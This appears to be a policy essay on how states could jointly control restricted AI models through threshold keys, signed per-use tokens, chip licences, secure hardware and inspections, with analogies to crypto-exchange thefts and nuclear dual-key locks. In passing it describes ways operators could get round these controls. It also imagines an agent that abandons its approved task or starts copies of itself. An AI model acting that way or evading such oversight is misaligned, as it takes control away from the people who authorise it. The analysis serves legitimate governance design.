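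To run the model, the operator sends the 23 to the custodians. Each custodian raises it to the power of its share, modulo 103. The first gets 23⁸ = 100, and the second gets 23¹¹ = 64. With ordinary sharing, these two custodians would recover the secret as 2×8 − 11 = 5. The same calculation works on the powers if squaring replaces doubling and division replaces subtraction, so the mask is 100² ÷ 64. Modulo 103 this is 79, because 79 × 64 and 100² both leave a remainder of 9. Dividing 34 by 79, again modulo 103, gives the data key, 93.

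Nobody had to calculate the 5. With numbers of realistic size, the partial results don't reveal the shares either, so the custodians can reuse their shares. Each custodian can also attach a proof that it used its real share, which exposes any custodian that tries to spoil a run with a wrong number.

The data key still ends up in one place, the machine that performs the last division, and that machine must not be the operator's ordinary computer. The custodians therefore have to encrypt their partial results for attested hardware, which combines them internally and erases the data key when it unloads the model. Threshold decryption protects the custodians' key from thieves and from the custodians themselves, but the hardware still has to protect the data key from the operator.

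### A signed token for every input

Tokens tie an approval to what the operator wants to put into the model. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, gave the idea a formal definition. Their purpose was commercial: a company could let anyone download its model and still control, and charge for, each answer. (OML stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal.) To run the model on an input x, the user needs the token

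p = σ(h(x), k)

Here h(x) ties the token p to the input x, for instance as a short fingerprint of x. The owner's secret key is k, and the function σ computes p from h(x) and k. The user sends h(x) to the owner, receives p if the owner agrees, and runs the protected model on x and p together. The answer must be almost the same as the original model's when p is correct and clearly worse with any other p. Custodians could hold k instead of the owner and sign jointly using a threshold method.

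After approval, the operator has one answer and a token that is useless for any other input. The formula includes no date or single-use number, so the token keeps working for the same x. Reuse hardly matters when the answer is always the same, but if the model gives a different answer each time, the operator could run an approved prompt a thousand times and pick the result it liked.

If a program simply checked the token's signature before running the model, a user who had the whole program could delete the check. Cheng and colleagues therefore want the check built into the model so thoroughly that removing it would take as many resources as training the model again.

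Cheng and colleagues prove that perfect protection is impossible against an attacker with unlimited computing power and an unlimited supply of authorised answers. Against more realistic attackers, they prove that a secure scheme exists if nobody can forge the tokens and if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for the kind of model in question. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that, if two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can tell which one the rewritten version came from. The proof shows that the goal is possible in principle under these assumptions, but it doesn't give engineers a scheme they can use, and the paper then looks for practical substitutes.

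A further theorem concerns the answers themselves. An attacker can collect N authorised answers and train an imitation on them. The imitation's average squared error will be at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once N reaches some constant times

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where d measures how complicated the model could be. An attacker willing to accept twice the error needs only about a quarter as many answers. The theorem assumes that outputs are numbers between 0 and 1, that the inputs are a random sample, and that the attacker can find the best-fitting imitation however much computing this takes. Owners have to keep the number of answers below the limit, but staying below it doesn't make them safe, since a cleverer attacker might need fewer. The problem isn't peculiar to tokens. Whatever form the authorization takes, the operator keeps the answers.

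For the check itself, Cheng and colleagues consider scrambling the program, which barely slows it down but has not been proven secure. They also consider running the check and the model inside secure hardware, which is much like AIGovTool with a budget of one. They thought this was impossible for large models because suitable AI chips weren't on the market. That obstacle is largely gone. The Future of Life Institute already listed the H100 as suitable in 2023, and OPAQUE has since run its key exchange on one.

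OML 1.0, the version described as ready to use, doesn't lock the model. Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath (2025) explain in *Training AI to be Loyal* how it works on the platform of their organisation, Sentient. A host that offers the model to the public must send each query q to the platform, which returns a signed permission string, σ(q), before the host runs the model. The host could also run the model without asking, because the string only records permission and the model doesn't need it to run.

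Hosts that answer queries without permission risk a fine. Before release, the developers train secret questions and answers, called fingerprints, into the model. Testers pose as customers and ask the secret questions. A host that gives the secret answer without a permission string for that question loses money it has deposited. By Cheng and colleagues' formula, a host that skips permission for a fraction α of its queries escapes n such tests with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. A host that skips it for 5% of queries has about a 0.6% chance of escaping 100 tests.

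Each secret question works only once, because the host can train away the model's response after seeing the question, so a model needs a large supply. Oh and colleagues report that about 4,000 fingerprints survived further training with their method, against fewer than 100 with randomly paired phrases. These checks might well keep a company honest, but a government that runs a model in a closed facility has no customers for the testers to imitate, and it may not care about the deposit.

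*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that comes closer to building the check into the model and needs no secure hardware. It multiplies the weights of certain layers by a secret number, say 0.25, so a later step has to multiply by 4 to correct the result. The scheme splits the 4 into two factors, 0.2 and 20, then builds the 0.2 into the model and withholds the 20. Deleting the check therefore doesn't unlock the model, because its calculations are still wrong without the 20.

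In tests on six small image classifiers, average accuracy barely changed (71.39% before, 71.38% after), while average running time rose from 209 to 391 milliseconds. An attacker without the withheld factors can try to guess them, and a rough guess is often good enough. With ten factors, an automated search of 2,000 tries restored the model in all three attempts. With 88 or more, the search failed every time, though a state could make far more than 2,000 tries.

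However, the scheme fails the silence test because an approved user receives all the factors at once, in an encrypted file with the key to open it, and can then run the model indefinitely without contacting anyone. Song and colleagues leave revocation and limits by time or number of uses to future work. They also assume that approved users won't share the factors. Every user's file contains the same ones, so a single user who extracted and published them would unlock the model for everyone who had a copy of it.

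### Thousands of checks on one chip

Authorization can also apply to the chip, whatever model it runs. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each AI chip. Each block does a simple but essential job, such as routing data left or right, and has its own allowance, which is zero when the chip is switched on.

To get an allowance, the block generates a random 128-bit number, and the chip's owner passes it to whoever authorises use, who signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into the chip and, if it is valid, increases the allowance. Every operation uses up one unit, and at zero the block stops working. The random number prevents the licence from being used again, which solves the problem of repeated use in the OML formula.

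To defeat Petrie's design, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits next to them, then do the same to each additional chip. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. In the main version, the chip holds only the public key, so attackers cannot undermine it as they can attestation, by stealing signing keys from the chip. The authorisers hold the private keys, and Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use them.

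A licence gives the operator a quantity of computing, which it can use on any model and any prompt. The blocks don't encrypt weights, so a stolen model would run on any chip that still had an allowance or was made without the blocks. For a restricted model, the design would make more sense combined with key release than on its own. Petrie proposes the design for future chips, and designers would have to add the blocks before manufacture.

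### Keeping part of the model with the custodian

In Scher and Thiergart's version of shared computation, the custodian holds perhaps one layer of the model. The 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 has 126 layers, so a custodian holding one layer would do less than 1% of the calculation. After an approved use, the operator has the answer, an incomplete model, and a record of what it sent to the custodian and what it got back.

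That record is the weakness, because the operator can use it to work out the piece the custodian holds. If a custodian kept one of Song and colleagues' factors and did the multiplication itself, the operator could send a 3, receive a 60 and know that the factor was 20. A bigger piece takes longer to work out but may not stay secret for very long. Llama 3.1 passes 16,384 numbers from one layer to the next. If the custodian held only a table of weights that turned 16,384 numbers into another 16,384, the operator could solve for the whole table, apart from rounding errors, after about 16,384 exchanges. Each fragment of text the model handles takes one exchange, so a long report would provide roughly that many.

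A complete layer also includes steps that simple algebra can't undo, which makes it much harder to solve for. The operator can still train a substitute on the recorded exchanges, and each day of legitimate use adds more of them. A custodian might withhold a larger piece, which would take proportionately more computing.

Distance from the custodian also slows the model. A language model produces its answer one fragment at a time, finishing each before starting the next. If each fragment requires a 100-millisecond round trip to the custodian, the model can produce at most ten fragments a second, and an answer of 1,000 fragments takes an extra 100 seconds. With several custodians in different countries, each round trip takes as long as the slowest response needed to meet the threshold.

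Cheng and colleagues describe a stricter alternative based on fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The operator runs the encrypted model on an encrypted input and gets an encrypted answer that only the owner can decrypt. The operator never has usable weights, and the scheme needs no trusted hardware. But it multiplies the running time by between 1,000 and 100,000, so an answer that normally takes one second would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours. Cheng and colleagues rule it out for full-scale language models.

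### How many approvals a day

Suppose a government's staff send a restricted model ten million prompts a day. If every prompt needs approval, the custodians have to give about 116 approvals a second (10,000,000 ÷ 86,400), and more at busy times. People can't read prompts that fast, though servers can easily sign that many approval tokens. So the custodians decide once, when they program the server with a rule for which prompts to approve.

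Now suppose the same ten million prompts belong to forty jobs, each with a written purpose, such as checking a power grid's control software for flaws. A reviewer with an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each request. If six of nine members must agree, the forty jobs take at least 240 readings a day. Each member government would need a small department to do this, which is possible, but the reviewers might still not understand what they were approving.

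| One approval covers | Approvals a day | Who can decide | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 10,000,000 | Software | Get one answer |
| A budget of 100,000 prompts | 100 | People, quickly | Send any 100,000 prompts |
| One job | 40 | People | Run about 250,000 prompts, supposedly for that job |
| Loading the model | A few, depending on restarts | People | Run anything until the model is unloaded |

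Limiting a model to an approved job is harder than limiting it to a usage budget, which hardware can enforce by counting. Releasing the key does not stop an operator from getting approval to check its own power grid for flaws and then looking for flaws in a neighbour's. To prevent that, the approved software would have to restrict the model's inputs to that job.

A single token can cover many prompts if the operator knows them all beforehand. The operator puts the 250,000 prompts in a file and uses the fingerprint of the whole file as h(x). The custodians read a sample and sign one token, and the secure hardware accepts only that file. This reduces the number of approvals to forty a day, and the operator still can't change the prompts. It would suit scientific analysis or translation in bulk, but not conversation, where each prompt depends on the last answer.

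People can also authorize use in larger units than the machines do. In one of Petrie's calculations, a million chips have a thousand blocks each, and every block needs two licences a day. That is two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second, but an official could authorize them all with one decision each morning about which data centres may run.

### When an agent works for days

An agent is a model that pursues a goal in a loop. It takes a step, reads the result and chooses the next step, often using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An agent that calls the model every ten seconds for three days makes about 26,000 calls. Each call contains the results of earlier ones, so nobody can collect the calls in a file and have it signed in advance.

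Custodians could treat each call as a use, but they would then receive 26,000 requests for one task. Most would be for routine steps such as reading an error message or opening a file, and the steps of a harmful plan spread over thousands of calls could look just as routine. Custodians could instead treat the whole task as one use. They would then approve only a goal, and within days the agent may be doing things that neither they nor the operator had thought of.

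Siddique's article describes a third approach, OPAQUE's format, as it applies to agents. The hardware receives the key before the agent's first request and then renews its permission on a schedule. Each renewal gives the custodians a chance to stop authorizing use. But the renewal checks only the permission and the software that serves the model, so an agent that had abandoned its original task on the second day would still pass.

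A workable definition would probably combine limits. An approval could name the task and expire after a set amount of computing or a set number of hours, whichever came first. The computing limit is more important because an agent that starts a hundred copies of itself uses a hundred times as much computing in the same hours. Something like Petrie's allowance could enforce the computing limit in hardware.

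The custodians could also reasonably require a fresh approval when the agent gets access to a new tool or outside system, but this is harder to enforce. The model only produces text requesting a web page or a command, and a separate program carries out the request. If that program runs on the operator's ordinary computers, the secure hardware can't verify what the tool did or whether the returned result is genuine. The custodians would have to bring the tool-running software inside the sealed area as well, and inspect that additional code before they sign.

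Refusal in the middle of a task needs a separate rule. In AIGovTool the next query fails, which is harmless when the task is analyzing X-rays, but an agent cut off in the same way might leave a hospital's records half moved from one system to another. The hardware could request a further allowance before the current one ran out, so that the agent had time to reach a safe stopping point if the custodians refused. It could also save the agent's state in encrypted form in case they changed their minds. The custodians cannot take back the work of the first two days, because the agent's notes and code are on the operator's disks by then, and the operator can give them to an unrestricted model to finish the task.

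## What each arrangement lets a custodian prevent

Through a key or signature, a custodian could have up to five powers over a restricted model: to refuse a run, to stop a run that has started, to limit a run's purpose, to deny the model to a thief, and to use the model itself. Most operators would want to withhold the last power. The table compares recovery-only custody with two kinds of per-use authorization, one in which custodians control the key to the model and another in which they license the chips, as in Petrie's design for embedded off-switches.

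| Power | Recovery-only custody | Per-use control of the model's key | Per-use licences for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a run | No | Yes, until an unencrypted copy gets out | Yes, but only on chips that need a licence |
| Stop a run under way | No | At the next renewal or request | When the licence runs out |
| Limit the purpose | No | Partly, through the approved software | No |
| Deny the model to a thief | Yes if the thief has only the files, no if the thief has the operator's machines | Yes in both cases, if the hardware resists attack | No, because a stolen model runs on other chips |
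| Use the model themselves | Yes, if k custodians get the encrypted file | Yes, unless the key also needs the operator's hardware | No |

### Refusing a run

Suppose nine custodians all object when they hear that an operator is about to use its restricted model to plan a cyberattack. Under recovery-only custody, they can't use their keys to stop the run, because it doesn't need them. They could threaten to refuse to help with a future recovery, but the operator can weaken that threat by wrapping another copy of the data key for a spare machine. They could still protest or use sanctions, but they could do that without holding any keys.

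Under per-use authorization, the same custodians can keep the model locked as long as no unencrypted copy exists outside secure hardware. One such copy permanently ends their power to block its use. They might not find out, because the operator could keep sending them requests for routine work while running the copy elsewhere.

The copy may well date from before the agreement. A laboratory that trained the model on ordinary machines had the weights in readable form, and sealing one copy later doesn't secure the others. Al Ramiah and colleagues would avoid this by having the chips encrypt the weights during training. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that states could use flexHEG chips, the AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures that Petrie and colleagues had proposed, to keep the weights of powerful models from moving to any device that lacks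 the same safeguards. They would combine this with checks that nobody is doing large training runs elsewhere. A custody agreement would need those checks too, since a state that can train an equally good model doesn't need permission to run the restricted one.

Small risks also add up, because nobody can undo a leak. If a model runs at 20 sites and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking a readable copy (an invented figure), the chance that at least one copy has leaked is 18% after a year and 63% after five. By then, newer models may have made the leaked one less important.

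### How many custodians it takes to block

The arithmetic of lost key shares also applies to refusals: if k of n custodians must approve, any n − k + 1 can block, which means any four under a 6-of-9 rule. The number needed to approve and the number needed to block always add up to n + 1:

| Rule among nine custodians | Needed to approve | Needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 | 9 |
| Simple majority | 5 | 5 |
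| Two-thirds | 6 | 4 |
| Unanimity | 9 | 1 |

The formula treats the members as independent, but states often aren't. Five of Forethought's nine proposed founders, including the United States, make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Any four members can block, but if those five voted together, they would need only one more member, so blocking them would require the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany to all refuse.

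Aarne and Petrie propose the opposite extreme for operating licences. They consider flexHEG chips that run only with a licence, a signed permission for that particular device from the government of the place where it is meant to run. They worry that a government could abuse this power to switch off whomever it liked, so they suggest that the chip could accept a licence from any one of several major states. With five such states, k is 1, and disabling a user would require all five to withhold a licence.

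This rule protects a company or a dissident group from a hostile government, but it gives the major states no control over each other's chips, because each can license its own. It also weakens another use that Aarne and Petrie have in mind for licences. They describe a government that reports some chips as lost after moving them to a secret data centre. Refusing to license the missing chips would reassure other states, but if any one licence is enough, that government can license them itself.

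The same report also discusses a mutual veto, in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing by withholding licences. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use it regularly. The veto is meant to give states that are falling behind in AI some leverage to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. A group of states that wants restraint from its members needs something close to a mutual veto, while a group that mainly fears abuse of the off-switch needs something close to the any-one rule. A 6-of-9 threshold is a compromise between the two.

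Custodians can also use a blocking vote to keep a security flaw from being fixed. Aarne and Petrie discuss chips that enforce an international set of rules and accept changes only if all or most participating states sign them. A state that secretly found a way around the rules could refuse to sign the fix and be the only one not bound by them. Custodians who must approve each update to a model's software could do the same with a security flaw. One custodian could keep the flaw in place if approval had to be unanimous, but under a 6-of-9 rule it would have to persuade three others to refuse without telling them why.

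To limit what a blocking group can take away, Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips might always allow some work, such as running models that certain authorities have already found safe. For a restricted model, the members could agree on a few permanent civilian uses, such as weather forecasting, and vote only on the rest. The approved software would have to restrict the model to those uses.

### Late refusals, stolen machines and custodians who want the model

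Custodians who change their minds after approving a run cannot stop it until the hardware next needs their authorization. If the hardware must renew its authorization every morning, an operator that loses their support at noon can still use the model until the next morning, including for whatever the custodians most wanted to prevent. Shorter renewal periods reduce this risk, but the model also stops sooner if the connection fails.

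The two arrangements protect equally well against a thief who copies only the encrypted file. They differ when someone also takes the machines, as when an army captures a data centre or a government seizes one from its partners. Under recovery-only custody, those machines have a working data key and will run the model for whoever controls them, even if the new owner can't extract the weights. Under per-use authorization, the model stops running when its authorization is next due for renewal. This protection is the main reason for a group of states to accept the trouble of daily approvals, and it matches Forethought's concern about an American takeover.

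Of the powers in the table, the last is the easiest for custodians to acquire by accident. If the data key is wrapped only under the custodians' key, any k custodians who obtain the encrypted file can open the model, just as in recovery-only custody. As in that arrangement, the remedy is for the owner to wrap the data key first for secure hardware, here the operator's, and then under the custodians' key, so that neither the operator nor the custodians can run the model alone.

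Nested wrapping lets custodians veto use of the model without giving them the model itself. However, if a fire destroys the operator's hardware, nobody can open the model file. An operator that wants to guard against this has to create a separate recovery route, and whoever controls that route may be able to use the model.

### When the approver checks only a number

Limiting what a run is used for is harder than refusing the run. Aarne and Petrie point out that malicious use often depends on what someone does with the results, which the calculation itself would not reveal. A custodian who reads prompts about flaws in a power grid has much the same difficulty telling how the answers will be used.

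Cryptocurrency companies have tried per-use authorization on a large scale, and two of the biggest thefts from them involved systems that required several approvals. Bitfinex, an exchange in Hong Kong, kept customers' bitcoins in wallets that required two of three keys for a withdrawal. BitGo, an outside company, held one key and co-signed withdrawals. In August 2016 Ilya Lichtenstein, who had broken into Bitfinex's network, fraudulently authorised more than 2,000 transactions and took 119,754 bitcoins, according to the Justice Department's *Bitfinex Hacker Sentenced*. The bitcoins were worth about $72 million at the time.

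Two weeks later, Bitfinex blamed a breach that had raised the amount of bitcoins BitGo would release "without BitGo realizing it or alerting us", as quoted in FinTech Futures' *Thieves steal $72m from Hong Kong Bitcoin exchange* (2016). The version of the statement now on Bitfinex's site, *Interim Update*, doesn't mention BitGo. CoinDesk's *What the Bitfinex Hack Means for Bitcoin Multi-Sig Security* quotes BitGo's chief executive, Mike Belshe, as saying that the company's software had "functioned correctly". Both companies may have been right, because software that checks withdrawals against a limit works correctly when it approves one below the limit, even if a thief has just raised that limit.

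*Could Morgan and Lichtenstein have done the 2016 Bitfinex hack?* (Gerard, 2022) gives the most detailed explanation, though it is second-hand. It comes from Phil Potter, of Bitfinex and its sister company Tether. According to Potter, BitGo's system checked each transaction against the wallet's policy and signed it if it complied. Bitfinex could change the policies over the same private connection, and a bug let it set one limit for all the wallets at once without anyone at BitGo reviewing the change. Gerard warns that Tether's principals have told many lies, but adds that Potter's version largely matches what others had said.

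*Don't Forget an Exit Plan*, a Bloomberg Businessweek article on Magzter, reports that the daily limit was raised from 2,500 to 1 million bitcoins. The theft then took less than four hours. At the old limit it would have taken 48 days, and someone would very probably have noticed.

Approval also seems not to have depended on where the money was going. According to OCCRP's *Confidential Report Flags Bitfinex Security Lapses in Huge 2016 Hack* (2023), a confidential report by the consultancy Ledger Labs found that Bitfinex had no list of approved withdrawal destinations and had put two of its three security keys on one device. OCCRP, an organisation of investigative journalists, could not corroborate the findings, and Bitfinex (2023) rejected them.

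The thief may not have needed BitGo's signature. For some customers, Bitfinex held two of the three keys, and IEEE Spectrum's *Hong Kong Bitcoin Exchange BitFinex Loses Nearly 120,000 Bitcoins in Hack* noted that anyone with both could have moved the coins without BitGo. Two months before the theft, the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, had found that Bitfinex retained control of the private keys (*In the Matter of BFXNA Inc. d/b/a Bitfinex*, 2016). A custody agreement for a model could have the same flaw if it gave two supposedly independent shares to agencies of one government.

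Custodians who approve millions of prompts a day must, as at Bitfinex, leave the decision to software that follows a rule. Anyone who can edit that rule has more power than anyone who can send a request. Raising an operator's budget from 100,000 prompts to 100 million should therefore require a slower procedure than approving another 100,000, and people from several custodians should check the change.

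After the theft, Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a policy group that counted BitGo among its donors, recommended something close to recovery-only custody. Customers would have full access to their own coins, and the company would hold one backup key for each customer. According to CoinDesk, a thief who broke into the company would then have to break into every customer's systems as well. This protection is weaker for a restricted model, which may have only one operator to break into.

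### When the approver sees the wrong request

Bybit, another exchange, required at least three authorised people to sign before its wallet released money. On 21 February 2025, attackers stole more than $1.4 billion from the exchange, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record at the time, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). Investigators identified the attackers as the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea.

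The signers worked through a web page belonging to the wallet service Safe{Wallet}. The attackers broke into a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and altered the page's code so that it behaved normally for everyone except Bybit. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer, the altered code swapped in a different instruction, obtained the signature and then restored the original transfer's details. Rivas and colleagues infer that each signer saw an ordinary transfer on the page. The instruction they signed made the wallet take its rules from a program the attackers had written, and after that the attackers needed no more signatures.

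The wallet correctly confirmed that the right people had signed the instruction it received. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) described a "disguised malicious transaction" and reported that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in the wallet's programs. Bybit also said the attackers had deceived its signers.

The signers had one more chance to notice the change, on the small devices that held their keys. At best, these would have shown the real instruction, but mostly as long strings of letters and digits. The clearest sign was a single field that read 1 instead of 0, which meant the wallet would run another program's code. Even a careful signer might have accepted that, because Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of the same type in January. The signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device, according to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*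 in Communications of the ACM.

Raising the threshold from three signers to six probably wouldn't have helped, because all six would have relied on the same web page. Each custodian of a model should therefore read requests with software they have built or at least checked themselves. Rivas and colleagues recommend a simpler wallet program that can only make plain transfers, and suggest that an internal service could have checked each transaction against set rules before it was sent.

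The equivalent of that simpler program would be an authorization request with four fixed fields: the software's fingerprint, the machine, the amount of computing and the expiry date. Each custodian's own device could display and check them all. The operator would still describe the purpose of the run in a sentence.

Approval controls money transfers more easily than model runs. A person who approves a transfer can in principle check the amount and the destination, which are most of what matters, and a theft soon shows up as missing money. A custodian who approves a model run can control which software runs, where and for how long, but nothing goes missing if the operator misuses the answers. Approval limits what the model is used for only as far as the reviewers understand the work and can see what happens afterwards.

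### Dual keys and coded locks on nuclear weapons

Britain and the United States shared control of 60 Thor missiles in eastern England and the Midlands from 1959 to 1963. A minister told the House of Lords that Britain owned and manned the missiles, while the United States kept a small force as custodian of the warheads (Hansard, 1983). *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how a British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Each government therefore had a physical veto. In the terms used for AI models, this was per-use authorization with a 2-of-2 threshold.

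The American veto was weaker than the British one. In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers had to correct the fault in all the missiles. Another launch officer recalled that looking for ways around the dual keys was "a game we all played", apparently with constructive intentions. Twigge and Scott think British crews could perhaps have armed their missiles on their own in a crisis, but find it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British, since only one American took part in each launch. The side that handles the weapon every day has more chances to defeat the other side's lock, and with a restricted model that side is the operator.

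A permissive action link, a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon, would have strengthened the American veto, because the crew cannot arm the weapon until a higher authority sends the code. It is probably the closest nuclear precedent for releasing a data key to a sealed machine, since in both cases the operator needs a short secret, held far away, to use something they already have. The Thors never had these locks. Twigge and Scott write that without these locks the head of Britain's Bomber Command had de facto control of the country's strategic nuclear weapons.

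Governments want nuclear weapons always to work when they order their use and never to go off without authority. Measures that serve one aim often harm the other, a conflict specialists call the always/never dilemma. The first plans for Thor favoured "never" and kept the warheads in storage away from the missiles. Preparing the missiles would then have taken 57 hours if the warheads were at the American base at Lakenheath, or 24 hours if they were at the main Thor bases, compared with 15 minutes if the warheads were already fitted.

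British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and in May 1960 it was decided that crews would keep the warheads on the missiles so that they were always ready. This made the American claim to exclusive custody look weak. A memorandum to US Secretary of State Christian Herter had pointed out that if America's only real control was one of two firing keys, the ally with the other key could equally claim exclusive custody.

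The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 tested the "always" side. Sir Kenneth Cross, the head of Bomber Command, later recalled repeatedly phoning the Air Ministry and the American Strategic Air Command and getting no answer, but one of his senior officers, Stewart Menaul, remembered continuous contact. If Cross was right, a lock that needed a code from London might have left the bombers useless in an attack. Without such a lock, Britain depended on Cross's judgement. A model's custodians would face the same choice in deciding what happens if they cannot be reached.

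The nuclear comparison fails because a model is in constant use. A lock that adds 15 minutes to a missile launch causes no delay in a year without launches, but adding 15 minutes to each of forty jobs a day means ten hours of waiting a day. Frequent use can also make approval less careful. A custodian who has approved ten thousand routine jobs may hardly look at the next one, while an order to turn a Thor key would have alarmed any officer who received it, and the officer would have known exactly what the key did.

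Copying is the more serious difference. Guards can count 60 warheads and notice if one is missing, and a thief who takes one has only that one. Someone who extracts a model's weights can make any number of unlocked copies without removing a single sealed machine. When an officer's elbow armed a Thor missile in 1960, engineers repaired the keyways and the Americans kept their veto. If a similar fault exposed a model's weights for one afternoon, repairing the machine would not restore the custodians' veto.

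## What must be installed and inspected at the operator's sites

Recovery-only custody requires little inside the operator's buildings, and no outsider needs a permanent right to enter them. The operator must make a deposit that custodians can verify, renew it with each new version of the model, and take part in occasional drills. Most of this can happen elsewhere. If custodians want proof that the deposited model is the one in daily use, the machines that run it need hardware that can attest to the weights they load.

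Per-use authorization requires the operator to run the model only on sealed machines that both sides trust, because a single ordinary server with readable weights would defeat it. The machines must be able to send requests out of the building and receive approvals. Inspectors must check that nobody has opened the machines, and the agreement must give them visas, access and legal protection.

Some governments keep their most sensitive computers off all networks. These sites can still ask permission to use a model, because the messages are small. OPAQUE's key exchange takes three: a challenge in, an attestation out and a key in. An attestation with its certificates is typically a few kilobytes, which fits into a few printed QR codes, so an officer could carry all three messages across a room on paper. That would be practical once a day or each time the model is loaded but impractical for every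 prompt, so a site that stays off all networks must accept approvals that each cover many prompts.

### Trusting a device that a rival helped to build

The custodians fear that the operator will get the weights out of the sealed machine, and the operator fears that the custodians have built in a way to spy on it or switch the machine off. Aarne and Petrie discuss how rivals might still come to trust the same flexHEG device.

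Adapting a commercial security chip would be cheapest, but Aarne and Petrie expect most of these chips to fall short, because companies design them to resist weaker attackers and rush them to market. Reviewers might also miss a carefully planted flaw. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards this way.

Rivals could instead design the device together and justify every choice to each other. A side that wanted to plant a flaw would then need a plausible reason for it. Aarne and Petrie think joint design matters most for the tamper-proof enclosure, since engineers can check software and chip logic mathematically but have no comparable method for physical defences.

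States that can't cooperate that closely could duplicate parts. All data would pass through two security processors built to the same specification, one from each bloc, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless unless the other had it too. One enclosure could likewise sit inside another. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a rise in overhead from 5% to 10% would not make the approach unworkable. If the overhead is a share of the chips' price, security for $1 billion of AI chips would cost $100 million instead of $50 million. These percentages are only illustrative.

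If the device locks whenever its duplicate processors disagree, a bloc that can secretly make its own processor disagree can shut off the other bloc's chips. Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger in letting each bloc build the protections for its rival's chips. They think this might work for the enclosure but not for the processor, because a hidden flaw in the licensing system could restrict the rival's chips.

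The factory also needs monitoring. Aarne and Petrie would install cameras, station a representative of each major bloc there, and exhaustively test about one in a thousand finished devices. If an attacker slipped in 1,000 doctored devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. But they also note that one compromised device may be enough to steal a model, and this test would catch a single doctored device 0.1% of the time. Allocating devices to customers at random helps more against such theft, because an operator that doctored one device would probably never receive it.

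### What secure hardware leaves exposed in 2026

Until someone builds such a device, states would have to rely on commercial secure hardware. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), this hardware should keep an AI model's weights and prompts secret even if an attacker controls the operating system, the network and the stored files. The remaining dangers include physical access to the machine, parts altered before delivery, flaws in the chips or in the software inside the sealed area, and stolen attestation keys.

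Some of the dangers are administrative. Anyone who can edit the rule about which machines receive the key can in effect decrypt the model. If the custodians withdraw a software version because of a security flaw but forget to remove it from the approved list, an attacker can start that version, obtain the key and exploit the flaw.

Inspecting the software is easier than inspecting the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a build process that always turns the same source code into exactly the same program. Custodians can then read the code, build the program themselves and compare its fingerprint with the one in the attestation.

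That paper did not cover the connections between AI chips, which carry sensitive data because large models run on many chips at once. Protection has since expanded to include them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that protects weights and prompts in the main processor, in the AI chips' memory and on the connections between them.

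Physical access remains the main weakness. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reviews two practical attacks, disclosed in 2025, that extract secrets from current secure hardware. Both require someone to attach equipment to the machine, and fixing their common cause requires changes to the processor. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to chipmaker AMD's secure hardware, explains that the design relies on whoever hosts the machine not to attack it physically.

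*TEE Anchor* points out that such attacks are impossible if the attacker can't reach the machine. A cloud company's guards can keep strangers out, but under a custody agreement the guards work for the operator, who is the potential attacker. With the hardware available in 2026, per-use authorization between rival states would therefore depend heavily on outsiders watching the machines.

Aarne and Petrie propose a register of devices, random inspections for signs of tampering, and tamper-resistant cameras. The devices could also log when they are switched off, and the operator would have to explain each gap. The cameras and logs matter more than the inspections when opening one device is enough to defeat the controls, because inspecting a random 5% of devices each year gives only a 5% chance of finding that device that year.

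### Resident inspectors at Votkinsk

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) let the United States and the Soviet Union station resident inspectors beside each other's missile plants. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had a similar first stage and which the Soviets assembled at Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, up to 30 Americans could watch the factory's gates day and night for up to 13 years and patrol the perimeter, but they could not go inside. The Soviets had matching rights at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

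The inspectors could measure any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, look inside missile canisters eight times a year, and X-ray each missile as it left in its railcar. They were looking for small but measurable differences between the SS-20, which had two stages and a second stage 2.87 metres long, and the SS-25, which had three stages and a second stage 3.07 metres long.

The X-ray machine, CargoScan, caused the most trouble. The treaty came into force in June 1988, but a year later Soviet officials still had to approve the machine's technical documents, then the equipment and operating procedures. In February 1990 the Americans declared it ready, but the Soviets disagreed, raising concerns about the storage of its magnetic tapes, X-ray safety and joint procedures. A missile that came out of the factory on 1 March waited in a building for eight days. It then left unscanned,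 although the Americans looked inside its canister, and two more missiles left the same day. The US Secretary of State protested, experts from both sides spent five days at Votkinsk, and scanning began by the end of March. The monitoring lasted until 31 May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA).

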